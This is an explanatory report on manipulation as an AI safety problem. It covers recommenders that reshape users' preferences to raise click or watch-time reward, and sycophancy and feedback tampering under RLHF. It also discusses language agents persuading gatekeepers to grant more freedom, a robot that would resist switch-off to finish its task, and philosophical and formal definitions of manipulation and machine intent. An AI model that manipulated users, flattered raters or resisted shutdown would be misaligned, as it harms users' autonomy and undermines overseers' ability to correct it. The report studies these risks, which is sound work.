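# Manipulation as an AI safety issue: how learned systems can influence the people they interact with

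## What is the manipulation problem in AI safety?

In AI safety, the manipulation problem is the possibility that an AI system that learns its behaviour from data or feedback will come to influence people by bypassing their judgement, even though nobody built it to do that. Researchers often explain the problem with the example of a recommender, a program that chooses which items (news stories, videos, products) to show each user.

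The owner of a news app might score its recommender by clicks. The recommender estimates which stories a reader will click on and shows those. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that if the score depends on how well the system predicts clicks, the system can improve its score either by getting better at predicting its current readers or by changing them so that they become easier to predict.

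A news recommender can change its audience without changing anyone's mind. Inflammatory stories can drive moderate readers away and keep the ones with extreme views, which may raise the recommender's score. The stories may also change individual readers. People who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and presumably take more interest in others like it. Either way, the app's owner sees the score rise, just as it would if the recommender had simply become better at recommending stories.

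Krueger and colleagues call this a form of cheating, at least for news, because the system has changed the task and left the intended one unsolved. The designers specified a goal, a high score, but not how to reach it. In any real setting, there are far too many unwelcome methods to list and penalize each one. Changing people's behavior is not wrong in itself. A good collision alarm is meant to change how drivers behave so that the crashes it predicts don't happen. The worry is that a system may find ways of influencing people that its designers never chose, and may settle on them because they raise its score.

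### The system as manipulator and the system as tool

A more familiar worry is that people will use AI to manipulate other people, and they already do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, describes how criminals can use AI-generated content to trick people into sending money, and how political actors may use AI to spread extremist views. In these cases a person picks the target and uses AI to get a result they want, whereas the news app's readers could become more extreme without anyone wanting it.

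*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the subject, makes the same distinction and covers only systems that manipulate without explicit human intent. It limits its scope this way because other researchers have already studied propaganda at length, and because AI systems increasingly show abilities their designers neither foresaw nor intended. This report also uses "the manipulation problem" in that narrower sense and mentions propaganda and fraud only for contrast.

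It can be hard for a user to tell whether a person or a learned system devised a manipulative design. Some subscriptions are very easy to start and much harder to cancel, and usually a human designer devised the obstacles. Suppose instead that a learned system arranged the cancellation page and arrived at an equally obstructive layout because fewer people cancelled when they saw it. The customer would be just as stuck, but no designer would have thought of the trick, and an investigator looking for an order to obstruct customers would find only a decision to count cancellations. The distinction becomes less clear once the company notices what the system is doing and leaves it running. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems no matter how unpredictably those systems behave.

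### How these systems learn

A *learned system* is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. One example is a spam filter that has learned to recognise junk mail from a million labelled messages. ELIZA, a conversational program from 1966, was not a learned system because it matched its user's words against patterns its programmer had written. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) leaves it out of its analysis for that reason. Most modern *recommenders* are learned systems. YouTube's, for example, draws on what people watched before to pick the next video.

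A *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a learned system that produces text. In the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next word of a passage, so that after "she put the kettle" it gives "on" a high probability. The passages come from the internet, novels and many other sources, and people in novels flatter, lie and threaten. A model can therefore learn manipulative behaviour by imitation, without being rewarded for it.

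The other route is through reward. A *reward* is the number that a system is trained to maximize; in the news app it might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that the system uses to choose its next action or output, such as "show a third football story to anyone who opened two this morning". (A real policy consists of a great many numbers, and nobody can read it as a sentence like this.) *Reinforcement learning*, or RL, is training in which a system tries actions and moves towards those that earn more reward. If the app tries cooking videos on a few football readers and they click, its policy shifts towards showing cooking videos to football readers.

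Clicks are a poor measure of a good answer, so developers of chat programs ask people to judge answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with that second model. If raters prefer numbered steps to a ramble in answers about a wine stain, the language model learns to give numbered steps. It also learns whatever else makes raters prefer an answer. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and one possible explanation, discussed in a survey by Carroll and colleagues, is that an authoritative tone leads raters to accept false answers.

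The *optimisation horizon* is how many future steps of reward a system takes into account when it trains. It matters a good deal for the news app, as some invented numbers show. Say that a reader clicks on 30% of ordinary stories and 20% of fiercely partisan ones. Say also that after 20 partisan stories the reader's tastes have shifted, and from then on the reader clicks on 50% of them. A recommender that looks only one story ahead will show the ordinary story, since 30% beats 20%. Over 100 stories the comparison comes out differently:

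- ordinary stories throughout: 100 × 0.3 = 30 clicks
- partisan stories throughout: (20 × 0.2) + (80 × 0.5) = 44 clicks

The two plans break even at 30 stories. Over any longer horizon, the plan that changes the reader gets a higher reward, although the reward still counts only clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Here, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward, even if the system never finds it.

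According to the 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues, YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term measures of success, and one original motive was to get rid of clickbait. A longer horizon may well do that, but it also gives the system room to influence users through slower strategies, which are harder to detect.

### From clicks to conversation

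Early work on AI accidents mostly did not address manipulation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, focused on systems that act directly on the world, such as a cleaning robot. According to Kenton and colleagues, it treated systems that only recommend or speak as having relatively little potential for harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the recommender example in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by showing them what they already like. He also argued that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by pushing users towards such views. He counted the resurgence of fascism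 among the consequences.

These two claims need different evidence. The first is about incentives, and the arithmetic above supports it, provided that the system looks far enough ahead and that tastes do change. The second is about what deployed systems have done. To act on the incentive, a recommender has to detect, in very noisy data, how its own choices slowly change a reader's tastes. It also has to gain more from changing those tastes than from matching the ones the reader already has, which is much easier. The evidence in the survey by Carroll and colleagues is suggestive at most. Platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which is consistent with recommenders having learned to favour them. But the way content spreads through networks, and the supply of and demand for such content, probably explain part of this. A recommender can also favour a post because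 it makes people angry today without causing any lasting change in them.

Outsiders have had little chance to settle the matter because they rarely get access to the recommenders of large platforms, and a company has little reason to help with a study that might embarrass it. The survey gives this as one reason so little research on the problem existed in 2023. Another is that philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, even between humans. A 2020 survey of AI safety issues had connected manipulation with only a few AI techniques.

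By 2021, attention had begun to shift to language models. That year, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind discussed "language agents", learned systems that can act only by producing text, and disputed the view that such systems could do little damage. They covered manipulation in a separate section from deception because an agent can steer a person without inducing any false belief about the world. For example, the agent might flatter someone into a choice, make them feel guilty for preferring another, or lead them to doubt their own judgement so that they rely on its advice. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among items that other people have made, a language agent writes its own text for one person at a time and can adapt to their replies.

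The audience for such systems has since become very large. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier, and note that research has shifted accordingly, from misleading content broadcast at scale to subtler influence such as emotional exploitation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than one billion active users across its products. By September, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted accounts and browser cookies, so one person could appear several times. The number of distinct people using ChatGPT is probably lower than these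 figures, though users of rival companies' products would add to the total audience.

### Why manipulation is a safety problem

Manipulation is a safety issue partly because it can harm the people being manipulated. Bengio and colleagues note that many ethicists regard it as harmful in itself, because people under its influence are not in control of their own behaviour. Several studies have also found more tangible harms, showing that AI products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. As of February 2026, however, there was limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory, or that it worked better than what humans write.

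The other reason is more particular to AI. Developers train and correct their systems using human judgement: raters score answers, users complain, and staff look at test results and decide what to release. A system that can raise its reward by manipulating those people damages the means of correcting it. Researchers call it feedback tampering when a system gets a user to give feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user. For example, a chat assistant might give poor tax advice but warmly praise the user's question, and the pleased user might mark the answer as helpful. Training treats the exchange as a success, and the next version praises users a little more. This failure is harder to see than a cleaning robot breaking a vase, because the user who received the bad advice reports that it was helpful.

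Kenton and colleagues also worried that an agent confined to text could persuade a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as unrestricted internet access or control of physical equipment. In 2021 this concern was about future systems. Developers have since connected many language models to the internet without any such persuasion, but people still decide what further powers a system gets and when to shut it off, and a system could influence those decisions in the same way.

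More human feedback, the obvious remedy for manipulation, can also encourage it. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that any system trained on human feedback can do better by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Raters could mark manipulative answers down, but only if the manipulation has not worked on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest giving the evaluation to a second person who took no part in the conversation. That should help against flattery aimed at the user, but less against a confident falsehood, which might convince the second person as easily as the first.

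## What separates manipulation from persuasion, coercion and deception?

Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both are *rational persuasion*, which means openly trying to change someone's mind with reasons they can assess. The staff know what she is doing and can still refuse.

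She can also threaten to sack anyone who goes home early, which is *coercion*, at least for staff who have no other job to go to. The philosopher Allen Wood defines coercion as removing every acceptable alternative, and what counts as acceptable depends partly on circumstances. For a salesman with another job offer, the threat may be just one more thing to consider. If the manager has no power to sack anyone, she is also deceiving the team, because *deception* means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief.

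Much influence fits none of these descriptions. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. Irving might nag her, charm her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call such tactics manipulation. They would not call dressing up for a job interview manipulation, although a smart suit on one day is poor evidence of what its wearer is like. So manipulation cannot include all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion.

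Four cases are useful for testing a definition:

- **A guilt trip.** Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to feel that way. She cancels. (The philosopher Anne Barnhill devised this case.)
- **Selective facts.** A man wants a friend to stay in town over the holidays, so every few days he sends her a report of a real plane crash. Every report is accurate.
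- **Graphic images on cigarette packets.** They show diseased lungs to smokers who already know that smoking causes cancer.
- **A changed default.** An organ-donor form used to register only people who ticked a box. The new form registers everyone except those who tick a box to opt out.

The guilt trip and the crash reports look like manipulation, but the cigarette images don't, at least not obviously. Philosophers disagree about cases like the donor form.

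### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Noggle sorts most definitions into three families. One treats manipulation as influence that *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But it would exclude all of Irving's tactics, and Mike's too, since Janice thinks about her trip all weekend.

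A looser version counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation. This covers Janice's guilt, but also the interview suit, the cigarette images and even the question "how would you feel if someone did that to you?" Some appeals to emotion may be rational, but excluding them requires saying which ones are, and that is very close to the original problem.

Some philosophers have therefore dropped the idea of bypassing and argue that a manipulator makes the target's reasoning worse. For Moti Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits people's ability to act on reasons to make them do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the crash reports well, because the friend does reason about her flight, but from a badly skewed set of facts. However, "reasons" can mean several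 things. Janice's reasons might be what is actually best for her, what seems best to her, or what she morally ought to consider. These can conflict, so it is unclear how to apply the account until someone chooses between them.

The *trickery* family starts from manipulation's resemblance to deception. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. He defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals, with deception as the special case where the faulty state is a belief. The friend who reads about plane crashes may come to believe that flying is dangerous. Even if she doesn't, and knows the safety statistics, she is more frightened than she should be and pays too much attention to rare events. The cigarette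 images are not manipulative on this account if the fear they cause is proportionate to the danger of smoking.

Mike's guilt trip is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whose ideals count. On Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Mike thinks Janice's guilt is entirely appropriate, so he would not be manipulating her, which seems wrong. Barnhill uses objective ideals instead, and adds that falling short of them must typically or probably be against the target's interests. Mike's sincerity then does not rule out manipulation if Janice's guilt really is excessive. But someone who passes on a false and harmful rumour in good faith may also count as a manipulator.

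Nagging is a hard case for both versions. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times isn't deceiving anyone, and a parent who gives in to get some peace may not have formed any false belief about phones.

The *pressure* family, which treats manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion, fits such cases better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, agrees to take it. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Mike puts this kind of pressure on Janice. The man with the crash reports doesn't pressure his friend, who would face no penalty for flying anyway. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept that it is only one form of manipulation.

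The easiest fix is to define manipulation as trickery or pressure. This covers the cases but does not explain why people use one word for two such different things. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, suggests that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces weakness of will, as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. This account may not fit every case of pressure. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor may not be making a mistake, since a good relationship with one's doctor has value.

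Others doubt that a definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases count as manipulation to the degree that they resemble clear examples. The relevant features include exploiting a psychological weakness and not being open, but no set of them is both necessary and sufficient. Cohen argues that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects the cases.

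The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Barnhill has similarly suggested that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. For example, we can criticize Mike for using excessive guilt to settle a decision that was Janice's to make, whether or not we call what he did manipulation.

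### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues think that a single feature does define manipulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are the authors of their decisions (or at least part-authors, since nobody is free of outside influence) when they act for reasons that they recognise as their own.
2. Persuasion and coercion leave people's capacity for conscious choice intact. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has no acceptable alternative, but knows exactly why she did it.
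3. Manipulation takes some of this authorship away. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel like puppets and may not fully understand why they acted as they did.
4. Once people notice an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration, and the decision is theirs again.
5. An influence can therefore take authorship away only while it is hidden, so manipulation is hidden influence.

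Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden if the target is unaware of it, or if it prevents awareness by undermining assumptions that people can usually rely on. They also require the manipulator to intend the hiding, which causes difficulties when the influencer is a machine. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people make decisions, and Susser and colleagues worry more when the influence targets one person's particular weaknesses, but their definition requires neither the exploitation nor the targeting.

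They give two cases about drinking. In one, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink, and his friends parade martinis in front of him until he gives in. This is not manipulation, because he can see what they are doing. In the other, he plans an evening of drinking that he agrees is a bad idea, and his friends know he worries about his weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. This is manipulation, even though the articles may be accurate and he is better off. By the same reasoning, the man with the crash reports is manipulating his friend only while she does not know why he sends them. If he tells her he wants her to stay in town, he is no longer manipulating her, even if the reports frighten her just as much.

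Barnhill's guilt trip is a problem for this view because Janice can see what Mike is doing. Gorin has a harsher case. An employee is competing for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of his aim. In a weak moment she starts drinking again, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that neither case is manipulation. In their view, the influence was coercion if the target could not resist it, and if she could have, she acted on bad reasons.

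Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues against reclassifying open manipulation as coercion. Coercion normally excuses people, but an unfaithful husband could hardly excuse himself by proving that he was seduced openly. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives have come and may still prescribe more of the drug, yet nobody would say that the companies coerce them. Openness also tends to give people more control, so if open seduction were coercion, secret seduction would be even more coercive.

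Cohen was replying to another philosopher, Radim Bělohrad, and these arguments do not address the possibility that the target simply acted on bad reasons. But that explanation would make the rival's campaign a case of persuasion, which Susser and colleagues regard as the model of respectful influence. Tempting an alcoholic to relapse hardly seems respectful. Open manipulation therefore seems to exist, even if hidden manipulation is more common and harder to resist.

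Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds an objection that does not depend on intuitions about cases. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride, and she notices. If manipulation must be hidden, he has not manipulated her, so whether he manipulates someone depends on how alert or lucky that person is. This objection seems less damaging than the counterexamples, because Susser and colleagues treat manipulating as something that has to succeed, as deceiving does but lying does not. They use a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. On their view, the salesman can have used a manipulative practice that failed.

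### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk's own definition depends on the influencer's attitude, whether or not the target notices anything. A person M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

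A manipulator in this sense need not lie or hide anything, and there may be excellent reasons for what he wants. But he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none of those reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference rather than carelessness, because "careless" suggested someone lazy and many manipulators plan with great care.

This account fits the relapse case, because the rival uses temptation to get a result and does not care whether it shows his colleague any reason to drink. It also fits the crash reports, whether or not the friend knows why she is getting them. Whether it fits the cigarette images depends on why officials chose them. They may have wanted to help smokers grasp a danger that smokers knew only as a statistic, or they may have picked whichever picture cut sales the most.

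Klenk also counts Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, but this is less certain. Mike thinks his fear is a good reason for Janice to stay home, and he tells her about it. If he would have kept quiet without that belief, he does not seem indifferent to whether his words reveal a reason.

The definition also covers much of ordinary life. Many sellers do not care whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons, and parents often use whatever works on small children. Klenk accepts that these are cases of manipulation, and allows that coercion may be a form of it too. His position is consistent because he does not treat manipulation as bad by definition, but we then need a further test to decide which influences to object to.

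### Is deception a kind of manipulation?

Susser and colleagues think nearly all deception is manipulation, because giving someone a false belief is a hidden way of steering them. But they think some manipulation isn't deception, because people can also steer one another with the truth. Cohen argues that the two only overlap.

Cohen's example of manipulation without deception concerns Nicole, who needs a shelf and is about to buy one. Her neighbour Isaac, who is fond of her and used to be proud of his carpentry, has been left disabled by a stroke and feels worthless. Nicole asks him to help her with the shelf instead, and he eagerly agrees. She has played on his vanity and affection, and he wrongly believes she asked because she wanted help, when she really wanted to help him. Cohen concludes that she has manipulated Isaac without deceiving him, because she does need a shelf and neighbours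 have no general duty to disclose their motives.

Cohen gives an example of deception without manipulation. A stranger asks a man in a bad mood whether a street leads to the market. The man knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but he has not interfered with the stranger's reasoning. In Cohen's terms, deception gives a person's judgement false input, whereas manipulation interferes with how the judgement works.

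Noggle's 1996 account would still count the grumpy man as a manipulator, because he tries to give someone a false belief, and Cohen admits that the example is not decisive. There is less doubt that manipulation can occur without false statements, since the crash reports are accurate.

### Are nudges manipulative?

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term *nudge* for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or significantly changing their cost. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging customers. A surgeon can nudge a patient towards an operation by saying that 90% of patients survive it instead of saying that 10% die. The changed default on the donor form is also a nudge.

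Defenders of nudging point out that there is often no neutral option. Something has to be at eye level, and a blank box on a donor form has to count as either consent or refusal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers with the example of a man going to a job interview on a crowded train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

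In 2016 Sunstein defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection, and argued that most nudges are not manipulative. He also doubted that hiddenness was a workable test of manipulation. If a government puts graphic warnings on cigarettes, he asked, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead.

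Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Nutrition labels meet neither condition. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota's campaign, which truthfully told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, because its purpose may not have been apparent.

On this test, whether the donor form is manipulative depends on its design. If it states clearly at the top that a blank box means registration, it isn't manipulative, even though some people will leave the box blank out of inertia, because nobody has hidden anything from them. If the designers put that sentence in small print and count on people missing it, the nudge is manipulative. Under Klenk's stricter test, designers who chose the default because it produced the most donors, without caring whether it showed people any reason to donate, acted manipulatively even if the form was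 clear. Klenk would add that their choice may still have been permissible.

### Why manipulation can be wrong even when it helps

Susser and colleagues think manipulation can be wrong even when it does not otherwise harm people, as in the case of the friends who posted the articles about calories. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they accept that manipulation can damage people's economic interests but think the deeper harm is to their *autonomy*, their capacity to make their own choices for reasons they can endorse.

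Hidden influence interferes with this capacity in two ways. People who do not know that someone has arranged their options to steer them cannot deliberate properly about those options. They also cannot fully endorse the decision as their own, because someone else's plan partly explains it. Susser and colleagues think this holds even if the person would have made the same choice anyway. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

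Sarah Buss disagrees with the autonomy argument. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not want to be rid of manipulation altogether, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the argument can reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to reach goals they have chosen for themselves. They can also accept that the games people welcome in courtship are not wrong.

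In a harder case from Noggle, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have supported her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her another way. One possible explanation is that he reduced her control over one choice to protect her control over her life. Renzo's explanation is that a manipulator uses another person's reasoning as a means to an end the manipulator has chosen. Even if that end is Tonya's own happiness, Irving has imposed it on her instead of treating her as free to decide whether to pursue it. This explains why his method seems wrong even if he was right to use it.

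Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. An interrogator might be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, as in the bomb case, or removes it, as when players mislead one another in a game. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation has no special wrongness, and that when it is wrong, this is because it violates some other right.

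In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when reasoning with them would fail or make things worse. Nicole's request for a shelf is an example. But Cohen counts as manipulation much tactful behaviour that other philosophers would leave out, so part of this disagreement is about how much the word covers.

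## Can a system without human intentions manipulate?

Philosophers developed most definitions of manipulation with human manipulators in mind, and many of those definitions mention what the manipulator intends. This suggests a short argument that machines cannot manipulate anyone:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So AI systems do not manipulate. When an algorithm seems to, the real manipulator is a person who made it or used it.

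Some accounts of online manipulation fit this conclusion. Susser and colleagues define it as the use of information technology to influence someone covertly, which makes the technology a tool. *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (Ienca, 2023) lists intentionality among four requirements for manipulation and reserves the term "digital manipulation" for influence that someone has designed to bypass reason.

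The human manipulator is not always easy to find, though. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos urging insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are repelled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this and does not seem to have manipulated anyone. A defender of the argument has to find another human manipulator or accept that there was no manipulation.

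In a simple example, two recommenders are rewarded for the number of minutes users spend online. Each shows Maya a post that enrages her, and each time she stays for 40 minutes to argue about it.

- The **random recommender** was exploring. It picks one post in a hundred by lot, to learn how users respond, and this was one of them.
- The **trained recommender** has learned that enraging posts keep Maya online, and shows her one most evenings.

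### Does manipulation require intent?

The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulators must have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it, but need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. For example, a man who says whatever might get him a loan from his sister can manipulate her without thinking of it as manipulation.

Baron's view weakens the first premise, but a machine may still not qualify as a manipulator, because a manipulator needs an aim and recklessness may also require some awareness. Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that under UK criminal law, people are reckless only if they know about the risk they are taking. The trained recommender may contain no representation of any risk to Maya. The company that runs it may know of such a risk, and on Baron's view the company could then be a manipulator even if nobody there planned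 to enrage her.

Klenk defines manipulation by indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons. This doesn't require a mental aim, only that the influence have a function. A subscription page that makes cancelling hard has the function of locking customers in, whether or not anyone intended that. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, and its choices are not explained by any goal of showing them a reason to watch. On this view, the trained recommender manipulates Maya. The random recommender probably doesn't, because the post's effect on her played no part in its selection.

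But the trained recommender would also manipulate Maya by showing her an accurate notice about a bus strike, if it picked the notice only for the extra minutes. Klenk acknowledges the danger of calling too many AI systems manipulative, and suggests comparing the method a system chose with one chosen to reveal reasons. Under this test, the bus notice would not count as manipulation. However, it seems that a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes would not count as a manipulator either, and Klenk thinks she is one. The comparison needs more work before it can replace the definition.

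We could instead define manipulation by its effects, as any influence that bypasses someone's reasoning or otherwise makes their beliefs, desires or emotions worse. Both recommenders would then manipulate Maya, but the definition would also include many influences that aren't manipulation. Pepp and colleagues show this with the case of Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The definition would count this as manipulation because the sight of the stranger bypasses Daniel's reasoning, even though the stranger is only sitting there.

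Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour must exist partly *because* it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face fails this condition because it would look the same whatever Daniel felt. The Instagram algorithm meets it, since it shows extreme videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to. Some moths have eye-spots for a similar reason. The spots startle birds, which helped moths that had them survive, although no moth planned this.

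This seems the best of the intention-free definitions. It applies to the trained recommender but not to the random one, and it doesn't depend on any claim about minds. But applying it requires evidence about why a system behaves as it does, which outsiders rarely have.

### What could count as intent in a machine?

The second premise is plausible if an intention is a conscious human state. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that existing AI systems are not agents comparable to humans or other organisms, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against casually saying that such systems "believe" or "intend" things. But "intention" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If manipulation only requires that the manipulator chose an influence for its effect, then the second premise must mean that machines can't choose influences this way, which is a much stronger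 claim than that they lack human minds.

A system has *functional intent* when its behaviour is best explained as chosen for its effect on some objective, regardless of the system's inner life. Carroll and colleagues use a definition of this kind and stress that it implies nothing about a system's moral status. The definition does not specify how to recognise such a choice, and researchers have proposed several more exact tests.

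Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with what an agent believes (how probable it thinks each possible state of affairs is) and what it values (a number, or utility, for each way things could turn out). An action was intended if:

- the agent performed it;
- the agent had at least one alternative;
- given the agent's beliefs and values, no alternative had a higher expected utility.

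They define intended *outcomes* separately, since people do not intend everything that their intended actions cause. Write EU for expected utility. Roughly, an agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if, for some alternative *b*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed at whatever value *a* would have given it).

In other words, once the outcome is settled, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer *a*. Suppose the trained recommender expects 40 minutes from the enraging post and 25 from a recipe. If Maya were certain to stay for 40 minutes anyway, the recipe would do just as well, so the recommender intends to affect how long she stays. Suppose she also misses dinner. Fixing that in advance leaves the recipe at 25 minutes, so the recommender did not intend it. (The full definition also covers agents with several aims, and excludes outcomes that contribute nothing to the choice.)

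Ashton takes a definition of intent from criminal law. In the basic version, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the death if he hits. The system itself must foresee the result, so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

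Criminal law also recognises *oblique intent*, which covers side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance does not aim to kill the passengers, but knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Another of Ashton's papers, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this idea to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. Ashton expects algorithms to do wrong more often through side effects than by aiming at harm, because they pursue one objective and lack common sense.

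In a 2023 paper on how to detect agents, Zachary Kenton and co-authors define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this as a test of intent. If a system keeps changing its behaviour in whatever way preserves its influence over someone, that influence is probably not an accident.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on both approaches. On their definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended the payout but not the damage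 to the car. Necessary steps also count as intended, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to stop people switching it off if it has to do that to get the coffee.

Ward and colleagues developed this version partly because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require a specific intended outcome to be the best possible. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with a video app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, even though it cannot bring this about. Ward and colleagues' definition limits intention to outcomes the agent believes it can influence.

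### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each test to Maya's 40 minutes online.

| Test | Random recommender | Trained recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Not intended, if it expected more minutes from some other post | Intended, since it expected no other post to do better |
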